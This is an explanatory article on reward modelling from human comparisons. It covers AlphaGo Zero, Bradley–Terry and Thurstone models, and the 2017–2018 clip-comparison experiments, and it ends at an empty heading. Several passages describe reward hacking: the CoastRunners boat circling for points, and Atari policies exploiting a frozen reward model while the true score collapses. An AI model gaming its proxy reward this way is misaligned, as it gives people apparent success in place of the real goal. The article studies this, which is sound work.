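# Training rewards from human judgement: reward modelling for tasks with no clear win or loss

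## Games with a score and tasks without one

Reward modelling is a method for training AI systems on tasks where no rule settles whether an attempt succeeded. People judge a sample of the system's outputs, usually by choosing the better of two. A separate reward model learns from those judgements to score any output, and training then pushes the system towards high-scoring outputs. Developers use the method on the language models behind chat assistants, whose tasks, such as answering questions, drafting letters and summarising documents, mostly have no built-in score.

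Reward modelling is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a program that plays a board game, the situation is the position and the actions are the legal moves, while for a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning had its best-known early successes in games, and a single game of Go shows how it works.

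### One game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version first learned by imitating human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program learned from one reward per game.

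Training begins with a neural network with random parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and a value, *v*, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The program plays both sides. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search produces better move probabilities, *π*, which the program uses to pick its move. The game ends when both players pass, when the program resigns a position it rates as lost, or when the game reaches a maximum length. A scoring routine assigns the reward *z* only when the game ends: +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

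Every position from the game then goes into a store, together with its *π* and the final *z*, and training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises inaccurate forecasts of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the value of positions like it. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those that the search found. The last term keeps the parameters small, which is a standard way to reduce overfitting to the stored games. The result of the game therefore affects the moves indirectly, because better values improve the search, and a better search supplies better moves to learn from.

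A single game scored this way gives little information about which moves were good. The winner surely played some poor moves, and these get the same +1 as the good ones. Over millions of games, poor moves turn up more often on the losing side, so the errors average out. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a late result is called the credit assignment problem, and AlphaGo Zero dealt with it largely by playing so many games.

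It could do so because a game result is easy to obtain. The first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, without human intervention. The result is also exact, although this took some care even in Go. The scoring conventions that people use are not well defined if play stops before territory borders are settled, so the team trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring and kept the Chinese rules for tournament games. Everybody also accepts the result, even players who disagree about which openings are good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi, which share these properties, and added a reward of 0 for a draw.

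The result of a game also doesn't depend on style. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37, which was so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Yet the move proved decisive, according to Google DeepMind (2026). If the reward had come from commentators marking each move as it was played, AlphaGo would have lost marks for it.

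Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A reward for resembling experts would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

The last property, that the result is the goal, matters most for what follows. A Go player is trying to win, and the reward is +1 exactly when the player wins. This holds only for someone who wants nothing except to win. If *q* is the chance of winning, the expected reward is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. A line of play that wins by 20 points four times in five is therefore worth 0.6, and one that wins by a point and a half 99 times in 100 is worth 0.98, so the program chooses the second. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes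 that AlphaZero, a more general program that also plays chess and shogi, often makes moves that look clearly suboptimal to people once victory is assured, since its reward doesn't favour winning by more. This is not a defect under the rules of Go, but a developer who wanted crushing victories would need a different reward.

### A game with a bad score

Some games have a score that doesn't match their purpose. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained a policy to raise it.

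The policy settled on an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after each hit. The boat turned in a wide circle there, timed to knock the targets over just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

The policy learned successfully, in that it found a better way of scoring points than completing the race. The points were exact and easy to compute, but scoring them was not the same as achieving the goal, as winning is in Go. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that is supposed to make the real objective easier to learn, and observes that in this case it changed which strategy was best.

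A proxy reward is the reward used in training, as opposed to the quality it stands for. In CoastRunners, the proxy is the points total and the quality is racing well. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which lists safety problems for learning systems, calls this "reward gaming". The boat hacked its reward without breaking the game's rules or exploiting a software fault, because there was a place where it could earn points without racing well.

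A developer could move the targets or add a large bonus for crossing the line, which would fix the lagoon problem once somebody had noticed it. OpenAI proposed more general remedies: let the policy imitate human players, who would nearly all try to finish the race; have people rate its attempts; or have it learn from many similar games what racing games are about. OpenAI tested none of these in the post, and conceded that what the policy learned from other games could be wrong. Reward modelling takes up the post's suggestion that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

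### Three ways to lack a win condition

CoastRunners had a finish line, and a program could have checked whether the boat crossed it. Some tasks outside games, such as doing sums or writing code that has tests, also have checkable results, and automatic checkers now supply the reward for many of them. Other tasks have no checkable result, for reasons that vary by task.

The quality of a summary of a long report is a matter of degree, with no point at which the summary wins. One summary might give the main finding but omit an important qualification, while another includes the qualification but is twice as long. Both are useful, and a reader could say which is more useful. A pass mark would turn that quality into a reward of +1 or −1, but it would give a barely adequate summary the same reward as an excellent one, and it would not reward a policy for improving beyond the pass mark. The task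 needs a graded reward, but neither the report nor the summary provides a scale for it.

Anybody watching a simulated robot can tell fairly clearly whether it has done a backflip, but the condition is hard to write down because the reward has to be a function of what the software can measure, such as joint angles, speeds and heights. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such a robot from human comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They make the same point about scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, and warn that a simple formula that roughly captures the intended behaviour will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Demonstration does not always help either. People can show a robot arm how to wipe a table, but a body with many joints and a very non-human shape is hard to steer, even for someone who can recognise when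 it has succeeded.

For a poem, people cannot even rely on recognising success when they see it. One experienced reader may admire a poem for its restraint while another finds it lifeless, and neither has overlooked anything. More careful measurement would not settle their disagreement, though it might settle one about whether the robot's feet left the ground. Averaging their ratings gives a number that may match neither reader's opinion. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts before there can be a reward, and that is a choice about what the goal is.

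Real tasks mix these difficulties. A reply to a medical question can be more or less complete, can be wrong in ways that a doctor spots at once but could not have listed beforehand, and can have a tone that one patient finds kind and another patronising. The difficulties are still worth distinguishing, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a finer scale helps with summaries but does not resolve a disagreement between two readers of a poem.

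### Why word-counting scores did not fill the gap

Researchers on translation and summarisation had automatic scores for text long before they had reward models. The usual one for translation is BLEU, introduced in 2002. It computes the share of word sequences in the machine's output, from one to four words long, that also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, the usual family of scores for summaries, mostly does the reverse, computing the share of the reference's words or sequences that appear in the output.

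Overlap scores compare a summary with one particular wording, so changing a single word can reverse the meaning while leaving nearly all the overlap intact. Suppose the reference summary reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library". One system writes "The council approved the plan to close the library", which is false but shares eight of the reference's nine words and six of its eight two-word sequences. Another writes "Councillors voted to keep the library open", which is correct but shares only three of the nine words and one of the eight sequences.

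Overlap may still be informative when researchers compare whole systems over thousands of sentences, because systems that translate well tend to share more words with good translators. It is much weaker as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits unrelated to accuracy, such as using stock phrases that references often contain. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) class BLEU with two common scores for generated images as poor proxies that produce degenerate solutions when optimised directly. They say this in passing, without a translation experiment to support it, so it is better read as expert judgement than as a finding.

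A more basic objection follows from how the scores are defined. A copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so an output that improves on the reference must score lower than one that repeats it. The Go network trained to predict expert moves had the same limitation, because a reward for matching experts cannot reward playing better than they do. Both scores also require a person to write a reference for each input, and it is hard to see what the reference would be for a request such as "write me a poem about my grandmother".

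### Learning the reward from judgements

If people can judge outputs that no formula can score, the obvious approach is to use their judgements as the reward. But reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, and each would have to be judged. Christiano and colleagues call direct human feedback prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The contractors in their experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair of very short video clips. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of computing. At the contractors' pace, one person would need between about 4,100 and 6,800 hours to make one judgement per game, or roughly two to three and a half years of full-time work. The true figure would be far higher, because nobody can judge a whole game of Go, or a long summary, in five seconds.

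When a task has no score, a reward can be learned first and then optimised. People judge a small share of the policy's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements. The model can then assign a number to any further output automatically. Training proceeds much as it would in a game, with the predicted number replacing the score. As the policy changes, people can judge some of its new outputs to train the reward model further. This method relies on judging an output being easier than producing it, which is plausible for a backflip but less obviously so for a legal brief.

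A learned reward also recovers only some of what a game result offers. It is easy to obtain, but it is an estimate and inherits any disagreement among the evaluators. It also remains a proxy, so a policy may find outputs that the reward model overrates, much as the boat found the lagoon. Evaluators mostly compare outputs with one another, while reinforcement learning needs a separate number for each output.

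## How comparisons become scores

Psychologists were turning comparisons into numbers long before anyone used comparisons to train a computer. In the 1920s, education researchers wanted to measure the quality of handwriting, which has no natural unit. A teacher can usually pick the better of two specimens but would struggle to say how good each is. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to compute a scale from such choices.

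Thurstone's method relies on people being inconsistent. An observer who sees the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression of quality a specimen makes varies, following a normal distribution around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The better specimen wins only about half the time when the two typical values are close and nearly always when they are far apart, so its share of wins measures the distance between them.

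In the simplest version, the impressions of all specimens vary equally and independently. The distance between two specimens, in standard deviations of one impression, is then √2 times *x*, where *x* is the point on the standard normal curve with an area to its left equal to the share of wins. A specimen that wins 70 percent of the time has an *x* of 0.52, so it lies 0.74 standard deviations above its rival. If it won every time, the method would give no finite distance.

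Thurstone started from one observer who judges each pair many times, but reward modelling usually has many evaluators and one judgement per pair. He thought it was safe, for practical purposes, to go from one person to a group, as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen.

### Taste tests and chess ratings

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each item has a positive worth *w*, and the chance that A beats B is w_A/(w_A + w_B), so an item with a worth of 3 beats one with a worth of 1 three times in four. If *r* is the logarithm of the worth, the same formula becomes

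P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and *r* is the score that a reward model learns to produce. The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50 percent chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent.

Several people have invented the formula. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, published in 1929 for chess. Bradley came to it through food tasting, where people judge more easily if they taste only a few samples at a time. In one of his examples, which tested four versions of a product, tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and nobody compared versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths (0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and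 0.14) still give version 3 about a 62 percent chance of beating version 4, because tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2. This kind of inference requires the comparisons to be connected, meaning that the items can't be split into two groups with no comparisons between them.

Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which date from around 1960, apply the same idea to players. In the form now common, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player expected to win 70 percent of the time is 147 points ahead. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to how unexpected the win was. A player with a 70 percent chance of winning gains 30 percent of the maximum adjustment after a win and loses 70 percent of it after a loss.

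### The comparison loss

To train a reward model, developers need a number that measures how badly its scores fit the evaluators' choices. Suppose that an evaluator compares outputs A and B, and the reward model's scores give A a probability *p* of winning. Let *y* be 1 if the evaluator chose A and 0 if the evaluator chose B. The probability that the model gave to the actual choice is *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these numbers, and the best scores are those that make it largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for one comparison is therefore

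−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

This quantity is the cross-entropy. One of its two terms is always zero, so with the Bradley–Terry formula in place of *p* it reduces to

log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the standard way to train a reward model. If the model gave A a 70 percent chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.36 when the evaluator chooses A and 1.20 when the evaluator chooses B. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen output's score and lowering the rejected one's. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model had given to the rejected output. This is Elo's update rule applied to a neural network's parameters instead of two players' ratings.

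The network is needed because there are too few comparisons to estimate each text's score separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public contest in which 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot had over 26,000 matches on average, enough to estimate its score. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each text appears in only one comparison, so *N* texts have *N*/2 comparisons, while separate estimates would need a number that grows at least as fast as *N* log *N*. A reward model avoids this requirement by computing the score from features of the text. If evaluators repeatedly prefer answers that address the question, the network can give a high score to a new answer that does so, even though nobody has compared it with another answer.

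### Three outputs on one scale

Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the score gap between A and B is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the gap between B and C is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If C scores 0, then B scores 1.39 and A scores the sum of the two gaps, 2.23. The model therefore predicts that A beats C about 90 percent of the time, even though no one has compared them.

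Now suppose evaluators also compare A and C, as often as the other pairs, and split evenly. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The scores with the lowest loss are about 0.69 for A, 0.55 for B and 0 for C. They imply that A beats B 53 percent of the time, B beats C 63 percent and A beats C 67 percent. Each prediction differs from the observed share by 17 percentage points, including those for the two pairs that the model previously fitted exactly.

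Such a pattern can arise even when evaluators judge carefully. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well, and that when it didn't, one item often had a characteristic the others lacked, which affected judgements of any pair containing that item. If the items are answers to a question, C might be the only one with a worked example, and evaluators might notice the lack of an example more in A than in B.

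With 100 judgements on each of the three pairs, the misfit would be easy to detect. Bradley's test, which compares the predicted and observed counts, gives a value of about 35 here, and any value above 3.84 is enough to reject the model at the usual 5 percent level. But if each text appears in only one comparison, no three texts are all compared with one another, and the test cannot be used.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

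Scores of 2.23, 1.39 and 0 give exactly the same predictions as scores of 102.23, 101.39 and 100. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine that constant. Thurstone therefore treated the zero of his scale as arbitrary.

For text, the problem is larger, since evaluators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Each prompt's answers then form a group that no comparison links to any other, which is the disconnected design that Bradley warned about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a recipe therefore need not mean that the poem is a better answer to its prompt than the recipe is to its own. The network scores both,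 but the scores depend partly on how it generalises between prompts rather than on evaluators' judgements.

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt does little harm when the reward only has to rank those answers. The policy does not choose its prompts, so the constant cannot change which answer is best. The constant does matter to a developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed score, or to find the prompts on which a policy does badly.

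In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) try to fix this for rerankers, programs that sort the documents a search engine finds for a query. A model judge, a language model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person, first scores documents in groups of ten. The researchers keep only the differences between scores, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these into an order for each query. The judge then applies a rubric, a list of written criteria, to each document by answering five yes/no questions, ranging from whether the topic is related to the query to whether the document covers it in depth.

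The criteria are the same for every query, so they can serve as the common reference that the comparisons lack. The method borrows from the statistics of examinations, which put pupils on one scale through their answers to shared questions. If *r* is a document's Bradley–Terry score on a given query, the probability that it passes a criterion is

1/(1 + exp(−*γ*(*τr* + *α* − *β*))).

All queries share *β*, the difficulty of the criterion, and *γ*, how sharply it separates good documents from bad. Each query has its own offset *α* and stretch *τ*. After fitting, *τr* + *α* is a score that can be compared across queries, because two documents with equal scores have equal chances of passing each criterion. On one set of benchmarks, the stretch ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90 percent of queries, about a threefold difference, so gaps in *r* were hard to compare between queries. The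 judge was perhaps more decisive on some queries than on others.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the calibration by having 46 paid annotators grade documents without seeing any scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after it. The researchers work at Cohere, whose rerankers are among the 14 they test, though the blind grading limits how much this could bias the result. The calibration leaves the order within each query unchanged, so it cannot correct a bad comparison. They tested it on search results, not as a reward for training a policy. The common scale comes entirely from the yes/no answers, so its value for poems or medical advice would depend on finding criteria that suit every prompt.

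### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions about evaluators that the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Each output has one true score for its prompt. Each evaluator perceives that score with a personal error and picks the output that seems better. For every pair of outputs, the difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

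The exact shape of the curve is the least important part. A normal curve gives Thurstone's model, which predicts that A beats C 91 percent of the time in the example above, instead of 90 percent. Bradley also found that the two models give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) shows that, under plausible constraints, the logistic version is the simplest model of paired comparisons by one explicit measure of simplicity. That is a reason to try the logistic version first, but it is not evidence that people judge that way.

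The assumption of a single scale can fail with only two people. Bradley describes two judges who tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons and the second chose it in seven. Both judges had preferences, but pooling their results hides them. The pooled test statistic for a difference between the diets is 1.07, below the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5 percent level, while the statistic for disagreement between the judges is 8.30.

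Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Scores on a line always have this property, so they cannot represent a loop in which C also beats A. A group can produce such a loop even when each of its members is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the gaps implied by the comparisons to add up, which is why it failed in the example with the even split, even though C never beat A more than half the time.

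The model also assumes that the chance of a mistaken choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Thurstone gave a counterexample in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, using three specimens that differ in how much people's impressions of them vary. One gap on his scale is one and a half times as large as another, yet observers pick the better specimen 71 percent of the time in both cases, because the specimens separated by the larger gap are harder to judge. A Bradley–Terry fit would make the two gaps equal. The same could happen with a short factual answer and a long technical one if evaluators differ much more about the second. Errors that all evaluators share, such as a liking for length, do not average out, so they bias the score.

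### When the assumptions matter

Some uses of a reward model don't require accurate probabilities. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the model only has to rank them correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency, and they show that, under certain conditions, a model that agrees with noisy evaluators often enough will also mostly agree with the true order. They propose a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier on single outputs instead of pairs, labelling each chosen output 1 and each rejected output 0, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

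In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) built reward models as small decision trees for simulated aircraft handling. Choosing each branch by how many comparisons it predicted in the right direction gave better results than an earlier method on most of their measures. A criterion based on the full comparison loss was slower and more prone to overfitting.

In reinforcement learning, though, the size of the gaps between scores can matter as well as their order, because training raises the average reward of a policy that acts partly at random. Suppose that a cautious style of answer always produces B, while a risky style produces A half the time and C half the time. With scores of 2.23, 1.39 and 0 for A, B and C, the risky style averages 1.12, which is less than B's 1.39, so training would favour the cautious style. The corresponding worths of 9.33, 4 and 1 have the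 same order, but the risky style now averages 5.17, which is more than B's 4, so training would favour the risky style. The comparison loss estimates the size of the gaps only if its assumptions hold.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network's estimates of the reward gap between two outputs approach the true gaps. Their error bound is loose when one output is almost certain to be preferred, because a small error in the predicted probability then becomes a large error in the gap. Moving a prediction from 50 to 51 percent changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 98 to 99 percent changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve outputs of fairly similar quality.

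Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, find instead that clear preferences are an advantage. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the output that the estimated reward ranks highest. Their margin condition requires that evaluators are rarely split almost evenly between the best output and any other. Under this condition, regret is at most a constant times the reward model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2*α*), where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when preferences are clearer. Without the condition, the power is 1/3. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without clear preferences, and the bound approaches 0.001 as *α* approaches 1. These are upper limits, so actual regret may be much smaller in both cases.

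The two recommendations serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A clear preference makes it easy to identify the best output even with an inaccurate reward model, whereas a close comparison gives more information about the size of the gap between two outputs. Luo and colleagues' result also holds for Thurstone's model and several others, so the benefit of clear preferences does not depend on the logistic curve.

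### Pairs, rankings, ties and scores

A single comparison carries little information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding up grades on separate criteria can always produce a preference between two answers, but a preference cannot show which criteria each answer met. The label is the same whether the evaluator rejected an answer for a wrong result or for missing reasoning.

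An evaluator who ranks four outputs produces six pairwise comparisons from one reading, but these are less informative than six independent ones. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, while four outputs can be ranked in only 24. If the evaluator misreads one output, that mistake can make up to three of the comparisons wrong.

Thurstone's model and the original Bradley–Terry model do not allow ties, so a judge must choose at random between two equally good outputs. This randomness averages out over many judgements of the same pair, but a single judgement gives a misleading label. Luo and colleagues point to two extensions that give ties their own probability, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 and the Davidson model of 1970. In Davidson's model, a tie is most likely when the two worths are equal, so a tie is evidence that the gap is small, but it does not show whether both outputs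 were excellent or both were useless.

Absolute scores would show that, and they would also settle the constant for each prompt, but people are worse at giving them. Bewley and colleagues cite experiments in which people found relative judgements easier and made them with less variance, partly because an absolute scale has to be held in memory and shifts over time. This difficulty largely disappears when the task has a right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on single solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Their output is the probability that a solution is correct, so a score means the same thing on every problem. The survey also describes work that adds absolute rewards to the Bradley–Terry loss.

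### Human feedback in machine learning before 2017

Early systems used both kinds of judgement. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watched a program act and gave it positive or negative signals. The program learned to predict those signals and chose the actions with the highest predicted values, so TAMER already had a simple reward model trained on scores.

Other researchers used comparisons. Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier had worked on learning rankings from pairwise preferences since 2003, and by 2012 they and their colleagues had extended the approach to reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour and colleagues had an expert compare a robot's latest behaviour with its best so far, and used the answers to estimate the value of new policies. Aaron Wilson and colleagues asked which of two short stretches of behaviour was better, although a simulated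 evaluator gave the answers in their experiments. These methods worked on small problems, often with hand-designed features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons with deep neural networks and tested whether asking for scores worked as well.

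## Learning a reward from clips of behaviour, 2017–2018

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether a few hours of human judgement could replace a built-in score. They chose tasks that already had a score, hid it from the policy, and used it to measure how much the policy had learned. In eight tasks, a simulated robot had to run, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole. The other seven were Atari games, where they blacked out the on-screen score. They also removed early endings, such as a run stopping when the robot falls over, because an ending reveals something about the goal.

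### Acting, judging and refitting at once

The policy begins by acting at random. A program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from its behaviour and shows them side by side to a person, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For example, they were not to give a player credit for having more lives left. Contractors who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes.

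The reward model is a neural network that gives a reward to each moment of behaviour. A clip's score is the sum of these rewards, and training fits the scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. No single comparison shows which moment made a clip better, but if the robot moves right in most of the preferred clips, the network can fit the judgements by giving a higher reward to moving right.

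Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards. All three processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps producing new behaviour, people keep judging it, and the reward model keeps changing. People compare clips most often at the start. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rate of comparisons fell during training.

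Christiano and colleagues refined the method by training three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and using their average as the reward. They also drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most, expecting those answers to be the most informative.

The second was an assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. If the plain formula gives a probability *p*, the adjusted prediction is 0.9*p* + 0.05, which never goes below 5 percent or above 95. This matters when somebody presses the wrong key on an easy pair. Suppose the better clip scores 5 points higher and the evaluator picks the other one. Under the plain formula, the mistake produces a gradient of 0.99 on the scores, close to the maximum of 1. With the adjustment, the gradient is about 0.11, so the mistake has little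 effect on the model.

### What people could teach

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were nearly enough to match a policy trained directly on the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers repeated the training with a simulated evaluator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. These figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the clips for two of the eight tasks.

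With 1,400 simulated comparisons, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was also high for behaviour that usually comes before a high true reward.

People sometimes supplied this kind of help deliberately. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions made standing upright the first priority, and training on human comparisons worked clearly better than training on simulated ones based on the built-in reward. That reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, the score depends on overtaking, which a random policy seldom does. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat A3C, a standard algorithm trained on the real score. It did only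 about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, so its advantage depended partly on which algorithm it was compared with.

Each Atari game needed 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were mixed. Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer simulated ones. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the policy trained on human judgements never got past the first level. A policy trained on simulated comparisons eventually did almost as well as one from ordinary training, so the method could learn the game. The researchers think short clips of Qbert may be too confusing for people to judge.

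The backflip had no built-in reward to compare with. The researchers judged 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and a one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, they taught another robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught a policy to drive level with the other cars in Enduro. The evidence for these successes is video, and the people who judged the clips had thought of the goals themselves, so they didn't have to explain them to anyone, as someone who hires contractors would.

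The researchers estimated that a day's computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and that the five hours of labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they expected diminishing returns from reducing the number of comparisons further.

### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated evaluators throughout. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy for Pong, a simple form of table tennis, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal because it was trained only on clips from an early policy. A beginner at Pong presumably misses the ball often and hardly ever wins a point, so early clips show much more about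 losing than about winning.

Choosing clips by the ensemble's disagreement was less valuable. In some tasks it gave worse results than choosing at random, and a follow-up project at DeepMind and OpenAI dropped the ensemble after finding no benefit from it. Showing clips rather than single frames helped a lot in the robot tasks. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this was true.

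They also tested comparisons against scores. For the scores, the program supplied the exact total reward of each clip instead of a preference, and the reward model learned to predict that total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed that difficulty.

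This experiment shows that comparisons can be the better choice even when the scores are perfect. The scores came from a program that always gives the same clip the same score, so the result is limited evidence about human scores. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they base this on their experience of running the project, not on a controlled test.

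### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

Comparisons are a slow way to convey a goal. A person making 750 comparisons an hour, each carrying at most one bit of information, supplies a few hundred bits an hour. Comparisons also convey little if the policy never does anything worth preferring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so nearly all clips of a beginner are equally useless. The follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dealt with both problems by showing the policy how an expert plays.

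They first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improved it with comparisons in the usual loop. Across nine games, mostly with simulated evaluators, the combination beat pure imitation in seven. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without them, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which both require a lot of exploration. The researchers call the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the expert played Pong poorly, losing the recorded games by eight points on average.

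In their most important experiment, they took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch, without collecting new judgements. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should train a policy better than one that is still being updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising while the true score collapsed.

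Human error can't explain this, because the comparisons came from a program that used the true score. The researchers found that the reward models matched the score less closely over a second or two than over longer periods, and that a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a model gives a reward just before the player picks up an object, a policy might earn more by hovering beside it than by taking it. The original policy had probably exploited some errors in the reward too, but evaluators were still comparing its clips and could mark the bad behaviour down. While judgements continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score but no lasting exploitation. Later developers of language models also collected judgements repeatedly.

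That remedy works only after the policy has misbehaved. In an Atari game, the misbehaviour only wastes some computing. Leike and colleagues point out that a personal assistant should never write certain emails, and correcting it after the first one would be too late. They suggest that people could also judge hypothetical situations, but describe this as a direction for research.

### Can a model learn what people want?

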